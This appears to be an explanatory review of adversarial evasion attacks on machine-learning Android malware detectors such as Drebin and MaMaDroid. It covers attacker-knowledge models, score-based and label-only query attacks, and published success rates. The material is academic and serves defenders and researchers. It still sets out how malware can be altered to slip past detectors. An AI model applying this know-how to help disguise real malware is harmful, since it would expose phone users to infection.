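# What an Attacker Knows: Knowledge Models in Adversarial Attacks on Machine-Learning Malware Detectors

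## How machine-learning detectors judge Android apps

A malware detector is a program that classifies other programs as malicious or benign. Older detectors look for signatures, which are patterns that analysts have written down for known malware. A machine-learning detector learns a rule from a large collection of labelled programs, so it can also flag malware that nobody has examined yet. An attacker may get a malicious program past the detector by making it resemble benign ones in the features the rule measures, while keeping its harmful behaviour. Researchers call this an evasion attack, and its success depends partly on what the attacker knows about the detector.

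Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022) observe in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* that Android is a popular setting for this research. It is also an attractive target for criminals. People can install Android apps from unverified sources such as third-party markets, which makes it easy to bundle malware with ordinary apps, as Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) point out in *Drebin*.

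### What an app package contains

An Android app comes as an APK, a compressed archive. Most static detectors use two of the files in it. One is the manifest, where the developer declares the permissions the app requests (to send text messages, say), the hardware it uses, and its components, such as the screens a user sees and the services that run in the background. The manifest also lists the intents the app responds to. Intents are messages that Android and its apps send to announce events, such as the phone finishing startup.

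The other file, classes.dex, holds the app's compiled code. A disassembler can turn it back into readable instructions, including the app's calls to the Android API, the set of functions that the operating system offers to apps. The code often contains web addresses too. Images, layouts and native libraries make up most of the rest of the app, according to *Adversarial Patterns*, a survey of attacks on Android classifiers (Bhusal and Rastogi, 2022).

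Static analysis works from these files without running the app. Dynamic analysis runs the app on a real or simulated device and records its system calls, file access, and network traffic. Some detectors combine the two.

Static analysis is fast. The detector that Arp and colleagues built needed ten seconds per app on the phones of its day and less than a second on a desktop computer. But static analysis misses code that an app downloads or decrypts only while running, and it copes badly with thorough obfuscation, the scrambling of code to make it hard to read. Dynamic analysis can catch some of this, but it takes much more computing time and records only what the app does during the test. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) suggests using dynamic analysis on apps whose static files contain traces of routines that load hidden code. Most of the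 attacks that Berger and colleagues survey target static detectors.

### From package to verdict

A classifier works on numbers, so the detector must first convert the app into numbers. Demontis and colleagues write *z* for the APK and Φ for the feature extractor, which converts the APK into a vector *x* = Φ(*z*). In the simplest design, each entry in the vector records whether the app has a particular property. For example, one entry is 1 if the app requests permission to send text messages and 0 if it does not.

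A linear classifier then computes a score:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The detector flags the app as malware when f(x) ≥ 0 and passes it otherwise. A positive weight pushes the score towards "malware" and a negative one towards "benign". Because every *x* is 0 or 1, the score is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, plus a fixed offset *b*. FakeInstaller, for example, is a malware family that hides in copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. Arp and colleagues list the five features that contributed most to its detection, with average contributions that add up to 3.55. Four of the five concern text messaging.

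Arp and colleagues write the rule slightly differently, flagging an app when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. Setting *b* = −*t* gives the same rule, except for apps whose sum exactly equals the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless apps, so the operator has to choose a balance between the two. A single suspicious feature doesn't necessarily get an app flagged, since features with negative weights can offset it. In a linear model, each feature adds the same amount to the sum whatever else the app contains.

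The weights come from training. The developer collects apps with known labels, +1 for malware and −1 for benign, and a learning algorithm searches for the *w* and *b* that separate them best. Both Arp's group and Demontis's use a linear support vector machine, which minimises

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Each term in the sum is a penalty for one training app. The penalty is zero if the app is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it, and grows as the app approaches or crosses the boundary. The first term keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training set, and *C* sets the balance between this term and the penalties. The weights depend on the training apps, so an attacker might want to know the training data.

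The training labels are imperfect. Arp and colleagues submitted every app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners, and labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten selected scanners flagged it. A detector trained on these labels learns any mistakes the scanners share.

### Drebin and MaMaDroid

Two research systems recur throughout the literature on Android evasion. One is Drebin, by Arp and colleagues, which follows the scheme above almost exactly. It collects eight sets of strings from each app. Four sets come from the manifest and cover hardware, requested permissions, component names and intents. The other four come from the code and cover API calls protected by permissions, the permissions the code actually uses, API calls the designers consider suspicious, and network addresses. Each distinct string becomes one feature, marked as present or absent in each app.

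Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues (2017) instead based *MaMaDroid* on the idea that malware makes its API calls in a different order from benign apps. For example, plenty of harmless apps record audio, but an app that starts recording only after checking which other apps are running may be eavesdropping on calls.

MaMaDroid first extracts a call graph, a map of which functions in the app can call which others, and traces the possible sequences of API calls through it. It then replaces each call with something coarser, such as the package to which the call belongs (java.lang, for example) or an even broader "family" (java). Finally it counts how often one package follows another and divides by the total:

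P_jk = O_jk / Σᵢ O_ji

Here O_jk is the number of times that *k* comes directly after *j*. If java.lang is followed by java.io three times and by android.media once, the two entries are 0.75 and 0.25. These transition probabilities are the features. Onwuzurike and colleagues tried several classifiers on them and got the best results from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A random forest has no single weight per feature, so the formula w·x + b does not describe MaMaDroid.

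| | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Manifest and code | Code only |
| A feature records | Whether a string is present | How often one kind of call follows another |
| Number of features | About 545,000 | 121 (families) or 115,600 (packages) |
| Classifier | Linear support vector machine | Random forest |
| Dates of the apps | 2010–2012 | 2010–2016 |
| Best-known result | 94% of malware detected, 1% false alarms | F-measure up to 0.99 |

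The two results in the last row cannot be used to rank the systems. The F-measure combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and precision depends on how much malware the test collection contains. *Detecting Android Malware by Visualizing App Behaviors from Multiple Complementary Views* (2024) compared the two systems directly by rerunning both, and found Drebin clearly ahead. It attributes the difference to Drebin's use of many aspects of an app, where MaMaDroid uses only one.

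Both original results also flatter the detectors somewhat. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, so most malware in the test had close relatives in the training set. When they withheld a whole family from training, Drebin struggled to detect it, although ten examples were enough to raise the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. Time does similar damage. MaMaDroid's F-measure fell to 0.87 on apps a year newer than its training data and to 0.75 after two years. (That was still far better than an earlier detector based on individual API calls, which managed 0.46 and 0.42. Package names change more slowly than the calls inside them.)

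The difference in features matters even more for evasion than for accuracy. If two apps differ only in that one requests an extra permission, Drebin gives them different vectors, while MaMaDroid gives them the same one because it takes no features from the manifest. Two apps that contain the same API calls in a different order have identical Drebin vectors but probably different MaMaDroid vectors. An alteration that defeats one detector may therefore leave the other's score unchanged, so a claim that an attack "evades Android malware detectors" means little unless the reader knows which features the detector uses.

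Onwuzurike and colleagues argued that their design, MaMaDroid, would resist padding with useless calls because a few extra calls barely change the probabilities. That may be true of careless padding, but Berger and colleagues list a 2022 attack that targeted only MaMaDroid and reduced detection by 100 percent.

### What an attack on a detector involves

Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker in terms of goal, knowledge and capability. The usual goal is to get malware past the detector, but an attacker might also want to make the detector useless by causing it to flag harmless apps, or to extract private information from it. Knowledge covers the training data, the features and the classifier, possibly including the trained values of *w* and *b*. Capability covers what the attacker can do, such as which parts of an app they can change without breaking it and whether they can alter the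 training data.

Poisoning attacks, unlike evasion attacks, require access to the training data. The attacker plants samples there so that the detector learns the wrong weights. This can happen when an operator regularly retrains on apps collected in the field, some of which attackers have supplied. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the malicious app, not the trained detector.

Researchers study evasion in the feature space, which is the set of vectors *x*, and in the problem space, which is the set of actual APKs *z*. In a feature-space attack, the attacker edits the numbers in *x* and checks whether the score drops below zero. A problem-space attack changes the app itself, which must still install, run and do what its author intended.

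Feature-space experiments are much easier to run than problem-space ones, and their results can look alarming. Bhusal and Rastogi trained a linear classifier on part of the Drebin collection, then halved its accuracy by switching twelve features from 0 to 1 in the vectors. But it is often hard to tell whether a working app exists for each altered vector, because a single edit to an app can change several features at once. Berger and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which feature-space attacks on Android poorly predicted what problem-space attacks achieve.

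### Detection rate and attack success rate

The detection rate is the share of malicious apps that a detector flags. This rate is not enough to judge a detector, since one that flags every app scores 100 percent. Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate, the share of benign apps wrongly flagged, often at 1 percent, and report the detection rate at that setting. Accuracy can also mislead, because benign apps usually far outnumber malicious ones in test collections. They made up about 96 percent of the Drebin collection, so a detector that labeled every app benign would have been right about 96 percent of the time.

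The attack success rate covers only the malicious apps that the detector originally caught. It is the share of those apps that the detector labels benign after the attacker alters them.

The two numbers cannot be compared directly. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 1,000 malicious apps at the same false-positive rate, and each continues to miss the apps it missed at first.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
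|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 940 | 600 |
| Of these, labelled benign after alteration | 470 | 180 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Detection rate under attack | 47% | 42% |

Detector B has the lower attack success rate but still catches less malware under attack, because it caught so little before the attack. Lowering the detection threshold usually makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms, so an attack success rate without a false-positive rate is little guide to how good the detector is. Berger and colleagues' survey uses a third measure, the drop in detection rate, which for detector A would be 47 percentage points.

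### Detectors in use today

Drebin and MaMaDroid are old (the newest app in either original test dates from May 2016), but researchers still study static, learning-based detectors. A competition at a machine-learning security conference in April 2025 had separate tracks for feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and the drift of apps over time, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. *DeepTrust* (2025) notes that the underlying benchmark caps false positives at 1 percent. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, treat such detectors as a first line of defence that needs constant retraining.

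The systems that protect most phones are much more elaborate. Google Play Protect, the scanner that comes with Google's version of Android, checks apps from outside the Play store against known malicious samples and then applies on-device machine learning and similarity comparisons, according to Google's *On-device protections*. If it finds no known malicious code, it can recommend a deeper scan of the code, for which the user uploads the app's data to Google. Google's *Android Security Paper 2024* says that apps submitted to the store go through automated analysis and that a human analyst reviews anything suspicious. Google reported that in 2025 it added generative AI models to help those reviewers, and that Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store.

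Newer protections also monitor apps as they run. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes on-device AI that analyses app behaviour, and a monitoring system for Android 17, due in the second half of the year, whose rules Google can update remotely. Such monitoring could catch an app that looked harmless to a static detector.

Play Protect also works at a much larger scale than the research detectors. Arp and colleagues considered a 1 percent false-positive rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 installed apps in 2012, so each phone would produce less than one false alarm. Play Protect scans over 350 billion apps a day, according to Google (2026). Most of those are repeat scans of the same apps, but a 1 percent false-positive rate per scan would still mean about 3.5 billion false alarms a day, so Google presumably uses a far stricter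 setting than the research benchmarks do.

None of these documents discloses the features, the model or the threshold. In the most specific public description, which is older, Google told SecurityWeek that it used some signals, such as requested permissions, directly as features, and that it also rated developers by their other apps. That rating depends on information outside the APK, which neither Drebin nor MaMaDroid uses. A measured attack on either research system is therefore weak evidence that Play Protect is vulnerable or that it is robust. Play Protect's extra layers may stop an attack that beats Drebin, and nobody outside Google can check how much the machine-learning part would contribute.

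## How an attacker's knowledge is described

Attackers start with very different information depending on the detector. Drebin's design is public, for example, while Play Protect's is not. Readers therefore need to know what information an attacker had before they can judge a measured attack. Researchers describe this knowledge in a compact notation that is fairly uniform across the literature, but the names that go with it (zero knowledge, grey-box, black-box and so on) vary much more.

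### Where the notation comes from

The notation comes from research on spam filters and network intrusion detection. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks on learning systems by three properties: whether the attacker can influence the training data, whether they target particular samples or accept any that gets through, and whether they want to get something past the system or make it unusable. Barreno and colleagues discussed the attacker's knowledge separately and were fairly pessimistic about secrecy. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, an assumption they called standard security practice, and were unsure how much a defender gains by hiding the training data. Hiding the features seemed more realistic to them, at least for systems with few deployments.

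Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added attacks on privacy to the scheme and examined the limits of what an attacker might know about the algorithm, the features and the data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) went further with a five-item checklist of what an attacker might know: the training set, the feature representation, the learning algorithm and its decision function, the trained parameters, and feedback from the deployed classifier.

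Demontis and colleagues built on this line of work in their study of Drebin. They treat feedback as an extra that some applications offer, and write the rest as a vector:

θ = (D, X, f)

D stands for the training data, X for the feature space (including the extraction procedure) and f for the classifier, with or without its trained weights. A hat marks an approximation, so D̂ is a substitute collection of apps that the attacker gathered, and f̂ is a surrogate model that the attacker trained. If an entry is missing, the attack does not use that component.

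The entries overlap, since an attacker who has Drebin's training data, features and learning algorithm (including the setting of *C*) can rerun the training and get practically the same weights. An attacker who has *w* and *b* gains little from the training data, because these alone determine the score of any altered app. Accordingly, the perfect-knowledge attacker in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* knows the features and the trained classifier but not the training set.

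In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) later split the last entry in two, using (D, X, f, w), where f is only the kind of learning algorithm and w is its trained parameters. This distinguishes an attacker who knows the algorithm but lacks the data, (D̂, X, f, ŵ), from one who also has to guess the algorithm, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). But f̂ now has two meanings. Demontis and colleagues use it for a surrogate trained with the right algorithm on substitute data, whereas in *Wild Patterns* it usually means that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm.

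*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), a study of attacks that alter real Android apps, adopts the four-part version and relates it to a scheme called FAIL. The name stands for features, algorithm, instances (the training data) and leverage (what the attacker can change), so FAIL puts knowledge and capability in a single list.

### Five scenarios for Android malware

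Demontis and colleagues define five evasion scenarios, in order of increasing knowledge.

| Scenario | θ | Setting | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified malware | | Zero knowledge | Releases the app as it is |
| Untargeted obfuscation | | Zero knowledge | Scrambles the code with a commercial tool, without regard to the detector |
| Mimicry | (D̂, X) | Partial knowledge | Makes the app's features resemble those of benign apps |
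| Limited knowledge | (D̂, X, f̂) | Partial knowledge | Trains a surrogate and lowers the app's score on it |
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f) | White-box | Lowers the app's score on the real detector |

The first two attackers share the empty vector because they differ only in what they do. Unmodified malware is a baseline. The obfuscation scenario uses DexGuard, a product that developers buy to protect legitimate apps from reverse engineering. DexGuard changes the code in many ways but was not designed to evade Drebin, so the changes may or may not affect the features Drebin uses.

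A single formula covers the other three scenarios. The attacker looks for the altered app with the lowest estimated score:

z* = arg min ŵ·Φ(z′), over all z′ in Ω(z)

Ω(z) is the set of altered versions of the app *z* that the attacker can produce, and Φ is again the feature extractor. Ω represents the attacker's capability, and the estimated weights ŵ represent their knowledge of the classifier. The offset *b* drops out because it is the same for every app.

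The three scenarios differ in where ŵ comes from. With perfect knowledge it is the real *w*. With limited knowledge it comes from the surrogate. The mimicry attacker does not know the learning algorithm, and estimates each weight from how common the feature is in the substitute collection:

ŵₖ = p(xₖ = 1 | malware) − p(xₖ = 1 | benign)

Suppose 10 percent of the malicious apps in that collection have a feature, and 40 percent of the benign ones do. The estimate is −0.3, so the attacker expects the feature to make an app look more benign. This method scores each feature separately. If two features nearly always occur together, both get large estimates, while a support vector machine tends to divide the weight between them. A mimicry attacker may therefore waste changes on features that affect the detector's output less than estimated.

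Demontis and colleagues expect more knowledge to help an attacker because a better estimate of the detector's weights lets the attack succeed with fewer changes to the app. This matters because every change risks breaking the app. The researchers think an attacker is unlikely to obtain the trained weights, and they include perfect knowledge mainly as an upper bound on the damage.

### One name for different attackers

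Authors disagree most about the attacker with the least knowledge. In the two scenarios with an empty vector, the attacker gets no feedback from the detector. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (Berger, Hajaj and Dvir, 2020) similarly uses "zero knowledge" for an attacker with no data before the attack, and classes attackers with limited queries as black-box. Its zero-knowledge attacker therefore alters the apps without querying the detector, which the researchers use only to measure the outcome.

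Even this attacker may know something about the detector. The attacks in that paper exploit a weakness in Androguard, an open-source library that many Android detectors use to extract features. Demontis and colleagues count the extraction procedure as part of what an attacker can know, so by their definition an attacker who chooses a method because detectors rely on Androguard has partial knowledge of X.

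He, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting*, give their attacker much more information. The attacker knows that the detector uses static analysis, but does not know its feature space, parameters or training data. The attacker can also download benign apps from public sources and see a confidence score for each app submitted. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, make similar assumptions for Windows malware. Their "zero-knowledge black-box" attacker knows that the detector statically analyzes the program's control-flow graphs, and sees the detector's verdicts.

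There is a good argument for letting "zero knowledge" include some knowledge. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who knew nothing about the features would not know what to change. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only watches programs as they run, so such an attacker could keep submitting queries without ever changing the detector's output. Anyone attacking a malware detector also knows that it was trained on malicious and benign programs, which is weak knowledge of the training data. Biggio and Roli therefore write zero knowledge as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with every component included and marked with a hat. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) states that an attack is impossible without even approximate knowledge of the features or of useful changes.

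That claim goes too far if it means that no blind attack can succeed, since an untargeted change might happen to alter the right features. It is more convincing as a claim about attackers who use the detector's answers to guide their changes. This also explains how the same two researchers could use both the empty vector and (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) in one year. The empty vector describes an attack that exploits no knowledge, and the version with hats describes the minimum an attacker needs to interpret feedback.

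Work on image classifiers uses the term in yet another way. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reviews defences that add a separate component to a neural network to detect manipulated inputs. In this review, a "zero knowledge" adversary knows the network but not the added component. Most malware researchers would call that attacker close to white-box.

"Grey-box" is also used inconsistently. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses it for everything between black-box and white-box. A grey-box attacker might, for example, know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or know the features and have data distributed like the training data. This definition covers both the mimicry attacker and the limited-knowledge attacker. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) instead defines a grey-box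 attack as a type of black-box attack in which the attacker also knows some measure of the model's performance, such as its accuracy. A mimicry attacker fits none of that survey's categories, because they know the features but neither the full model nor its accuracy.

"Black-box" usually means that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as it does for Aryal and colleagues. But *The Attack Generator* (2019), which draws its examples from autonomous driving, reserves "full black-box" for attackers who cannot observe any outputs, and uses separate names for those who see scores or have a limited number of queries. Berger and colleagues (2020) also count limited access to the training data as black-box, though NIST's definitions would suggest calling it grey-box. "White-box" varies least in meaning. It nearly always means full knowledge, though papers differ on whether that includes the training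 data.

### Feedback and query budget

Treating feedback separately from knowledge removes much of this confusion. For each submission, an attacker may get no feedback, just a label (malicious or benign), or a score showing the detector's confidence. NIST calls attacks that use labels "decision-based" and attacks that use scores "score-based". It lists query access among the attacker's capabilities, along with control over test data, whereas *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* lists feedback under knowledge. Either choice is defensible, because submitting an app is something the attacker can do and the detector's response adds to what they know.

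Feedback can also improve a surrogate. In the 2014 framework, an attacker who can query the detector labels the substitute collection with the detector's answers, so the surrogate learns to copy the detector, including its mistakes. Without queries, the attacker has to use the true labels, and the surrogate may be a poor copy unless the detector is very accurate.

Scores are more useful to an attacker than labels because they show partial progress. Ling and colleagues define the attacker's problem separately for the two cases. With scores, the attacker tries to lower the predicted probability of malware as far as possible, so any change that lowers it is progress. With only labels, the detector's answer stays "malicious" until some combination of changes succeeds.

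Whether a real attacker would see scores is debatable. He et al. justify the assumption with VirusTotal, where the share of antivirus engines that flag a file can serve as a confidence value. That share is a reasonable stand-in, but it combines the verdicts of many products, so it is not evidence that any one of them reveals its own score. They acknowledge that some detectors may give an attacker less information.

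The query budget is the number of submissions the attacker can make. He and colleagues treat it as a measure of the attacker's strength, since queries cost money and each one increases the risk of discovery. Barreno and colleagues had already suggested to defenders that a sudden cluster of submissions near the decision boundary could be a sign of systematic probing. Budgets vary a great deal between studies. For machine learning in general, NIST says that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

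A query limit is easier to enforce on a server than on a phone. Drebin can run on the phone, where an attacker with a copy could presumably test as many apps as they liked without the operator noticing. For such a detector, results from a study that allows only ten queries may understate the threat.

An attacker can know more about a detector than another attacker does and still get less feedback from it. The limited-knowledge attacker against Drebin knows the exact feature space but never queries the detector, while the "zero knowledge" attacker of He and colleagues does not know the feature space but sees the detector's scores. Neither attacker is stronger in every respect, and an evaluation against one gives little evidence of how a detector would perform against the other.

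### An example with five features

A toy detector illustrates these differences. It has five features, A to E, with weights 2.5, 1, −0.5, −2 and −1, and an offset *b* of −1. It scores apps as Drebin does and flags those that score zero or more. A malicious app has features A and B, so it scores 2.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5. The attacker cannot remove either feature without breaking the app, but can add any combination of C, D and E.

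| Features added | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | Malicious |
| C | 2 | Malicious |
| D | 0.5 | Malicious |
| E | 1.5 | Malicious |
| C and D | 0 | Malicious |
| C and E | 1 | Malicious |
| D and E | −0.5 | Benign |
| C, D and E | −1 | Benign |

An attacker with full knowledge adds D and E, the features with the most negative weights, and lowers the score to −0.5. No single addition is enough.

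A partial-knowledge attacker relies on a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's estimated weights rank the features E, C, D, from most to least useful. The attacker adds E and then C, which leaves the real score at 1, and succeeds only after adding D. Because the ranking is wrong, the attacker has to make one extra change. An attacker with no information, who picks two features at random, succeeds one time in three.

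The value of knowledge depends on the attacker's capability. All three attackers succeed if they can add everything. If they can make only two additions, the one with full knowledge still succeeds, but the one with this surrogate always fails, which is worse than guessing. This surrogate's ranking is unlucky, since any surrogate that ranked D and E in the top two, in either order, would have done as well as full knowledge. If the attacker cannot add D, the lowest possible score is 1, and even full knowledge doesn't help.

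Now suppose the attacker doesn't know the weights but can query the detector. They submit the original app, then three versions that add C, D and E respectively. If the detector returns scores, it gives 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives −0.5, −2 and −1, which are exactly the weights of C, D and E, so four queries are enough to learn everything the attacker needs from full knowledge.

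If the detector returns only labels, the same four queries all come back "malicious". The attacker learns that no single addition is enough, but not which feature helps most, and has to try pairs next. One more query has a one in three chance of finding the right pair, two have a two in three chance, and three are certain to find it.

The attacker with scores can add up the effects of D and E only because they also know that the detector is linear. In a random forest such as MaMaDroid's, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so an attacker who tests single additions may learn little about combinations. Barreno and colleagues argued more generally that a few well-chosen probes may be enough for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, while one who knows nothing about the boundary might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the space, which in this example is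 only eight combinations.

Real detectors have many more features. Measuring Drebin's weights one at a time would take about 545,000 queries, even with exact scores and a linear model. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries needs another source of information, besides the detector's outputs, about which features to try first.

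## Attacks with zero knowledge of the detector

Some attackers alter an app, release it and never see how the detector responds. Others know just as little at first but can submit apps to the detector and soon learn about it from the results.

### Attackers without feedback

In 2017, Demontis and colleagues tested how blind changes affect Drebin. They took about 1,500 malicious apps from two public collections and obfuscated them with DexGuard, a commercial tool, in seven ways that ranged from renaming classes to encrypting much of the code, producing about 10,500 obfuscated apps. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the detection rate never fell below 90 percent. Without obfuscation, the best of the classifiers they compared caught just over 96 percent.

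Drebin gives an altered app *z*′ the same score as the original *z* if both have the same feature vector, Φ(*z*′) = Φ(*z*), however different their code looks. Many of DexGuard's changes leave the feature vector as it was. DexGuard can rename functions that the developer wrote, but not Android system functions, because the app would then fail to find them. Drebin's API features are all names of system functions, so renaming leaves them unchanged. DexGuard also leaves the manifest almost intact, because Android has to read it to install and start the app.

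Some of the seven treatments removed features. Encrypting text in the code hid web addresses. Encrypting whole classes was the most effective treatment because it removed some of the API calls. But the manifest features were still there, and the remaining evidence was enough to detect most of the apps.

The result has two weaknesses. Some of the 1,500 apps were also in the Drebin collection, so the detector may have trained on the originals. Demontis and colleagues also left out packers, which hide an app's entire code until it runs and which they thought might defeat static analysis completely. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that partial obfuscation does little harm to a detector whose features it mostly leaves unchanged.

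Berger and colleagues got a very different result in 2020, also without feedback from the detectors. Their attacks cut the detection rate of some detectors to 0 percent by exploiting the weakness in Androguard, the shared feature-extraction library, which had not kept pace with updates to Android.

The classifier's weights hardly matter in such a case, because the classifier cannot use evidence that the extractor Φ fails to report. More training on the same faulty features may not help. Such a failure can affect many detectors; Berger and colleagues cite more than twenty papers on detectors that use Androguard. The version of Drebin that Demontis and colleagues tested used it too, so the same library (though perhaps not the same release) handled one set of blind changes well and another badly.

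The 0 percent figure somewhat overstates the threat, because Berger and colleagues found that some of their altered apps no longer worked, even though tests still classed them as malicious.

The attacker had no information about any particular detector, but knew how people usually build detectors and could guess that a given target was built the same way. If the target used a different library, the guess would probably be wrong. Demontis and colleagues' definition would count this case as partial knowledge.

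"Zero knowledge of the detector" seems a fair description of that bet, provided the study names the public components the attack relies on. Those components matter to a defender because a company can hide its training data, feature list and weights and still be exposed through a library that anyone can download and study. Running two detectors side by side adds little protection if both use the same library. Repairing the library helps every detector that installs the update.

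More recent figures suggest that much malware evades detection without any changes. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on malware from later years. They report a misclassification rate of 63.8 percent for malware from 2022. The rate is 46.9 percent if at least four antivirus scanners, rather than two, must flag an app for it to count as malware. Demontis and colleagues split their apps at random, so their detector did not have to cope with malware newer than its training data. Their 90 percent figure is a historical result and a poor guide to what a blind attacker can achieve today.

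### How scores substitute for knowledge

The toy detector with five features gave away its weights through the differences between scores. The same subtraction works on any linear detector, even if the attacker doesn't know which features a change affects:

f(Φ(z′)) − f(Φ(z)) = w·(Φ(z′) − Φ(z))

The attacker needs only the two scores on the left-hand side, while everything the defender wants to keep secret is on the right. The difference between the scores also includes the effect of features the attacker changed unintentionally, which someone working from the weights might overlook.

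Even an unchanged score is informative, since it suggests that the detector ignores the part of the app the attacker changed. If repeated changes to the manifest have no effect, the detector may be one like MaMaDroid, which reads only the code.

Measuring every possible change separately would still take far too many queries. The method of He and colleagues (2023) reduces the number by assuming that similar changes have similar effects. It arranges the possible changes in a tree according to their meaning, and uses each score to adjust the chance of picking other changes from the same branch. The first few queries can show which broad type of feature the detector uses. The assumption is only a rule of thumb, because Drebin learns a separate weight for every string, so two closely related strings may move the score in opposite directions.

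### Guided search against random choice

He and colleagues tested the method on 151,637 apps, of which 15,778 were malicious. They trained the detectors on apps from 2016 and 2017 and attacked them with malware from 2018, as would happen to a deployed detector. Each test used 100 malicious apps that the detector had originally caught, with a budget of 10 to 40 queries per app. For comparison, they also chose changes at random from the same set. The table gives attack success rates for three of the detectors. APIGraph is a variant of Drebin that groups API calls with similar functions.

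| Detector | Choice of changes | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Guided | 57% | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| Drebin | Random | 39% | 62% | 85% | 90% |
| APIGraph | Guided | 50% | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| APIGraph | Random | 35% | 58% | 76% | 87% |
| MaMaDroid (random forest) | Guided | 92% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| MaMaDroid (random forest) | Random | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

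Against Drebin, guiding the search adds 18 points at 10 queries but only two at 30. This is only weak evidence that guidance hardly matters once an attacker has a few dozen queries.

The gap narrows partly because neither method can exceed 100 percent. If each method succeeded on a constant share of the remaining apps with every ten queries, guided search would rise from 57 percent to 82, 92 and 97 percent at the larger budgets, and random choice would rise from 39 percent to 63, 77 and 86 percent. Both predictions are fairly close to the table. The predicted gap shrinks from 18 points to about 10, even though guidance stays just as useful per query.

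Chance probably accounts for much of the rest, since it can easily produce a difference of five points in a test of 100 apps. Random choice against another version of MaMaDroid that used a nearest-neighbour classifier succeeded on 92 percent of apps with 10 queries and 86 percent with 30, and the extra queries are very unlikely to have made the attack worse. The gap for Drebin also widens again to 10 points at 40 queries.

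He and colleagues also describe a separate run against Drebin with a budget of 40 queries. Guided search succeeded on 74 of 100 apps and random choice on 54. These counts seem inconsistent with the 100 and 90 percent in the table. Perhaps the percentages exclude apps that the attack failed to process, since He and colleagues excluded timeouts in another experiment, but this is a guess. If the counts are the better measure, guidance still raised the success rate by 20 percentage points at the largest budget. It saved few queries per success, with an average of 9.0 against 9.9 for random choice.

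The success of random choice is more worrying for defenders than the size of the gap. Random choice makes no use of the scores, so, as He and colleagues also argue, the results must come from the changes themselves, many of which add material from benign apps. In Drebin's sum, enough benign-looking material can outweigh the suspicious features even if nobody selects it carefully. MaMaDroid did even worse. Its designers had expected a few extra calls to make little difference, but these changes added whole components, each with many calls.

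Judging a query attack therefore requires a random baseline. Without one, readers may credit the search method with successes that random changes would also have achieved. McFadden and colleagues criticise earlier research for introducing new changes and new search methods together, which makes it impossible to tell which improved the results.

Results also depend heavily on how many queries the attacker can make. He and colleagues attacked FD-VAE, a detector designed to resist evasion partly by flagging apps that look unlike its training data. Guided search succeeded on 26 percent of apps with 10 queries, 50 percent with 20 and 77 percent with 30. A developer who tested with only 10 queries might have called the detector robust. The method also reduced the number of commercial scanners that flagged the altered apps, though this reveals little about which part of each product failed.

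### Attackers who see only labels

The guided method needs scores, and He and colleagues concede that it may not work on detectors that hide them. But labels alone can be enough for an attacker, especially one who knows something about the features.

*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who knows only that the detector uses a function call graph, as MaMaDroid does. The attacker does not know whether the detector groups the calls by class, package or family, how it converts the graph into numbers, or which classifier it uses. The detector returns only "malicious" or "benign".

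The method maintains a separate population of candidate alterations for each possible grouping. It selects for candidates that evade detection better and change less. Over many rounds, the populations based on wrong guesses shrink and the one based on the right guess grows, so the attacker can infer a missing part of the feature space from labels alone. The method also trains a surrogate on the detector's outputs to do some of the evaluation, which reduces the number of queries.

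Li and colleagues used more than 44,000 apps and 32 target models, built from MaMaDroid, APIGraph and a graph neural network. They attacked each model with 100 malicious apps it had detected, and the average success rate was 99.9 percent. They say a successful attack needs only dozens of queries. They also trained a version of MaMaDroid on older apps and attacked it with malware from the following year. These attacks succeeded every time in all four test periods, the last of which used malware from 2020.

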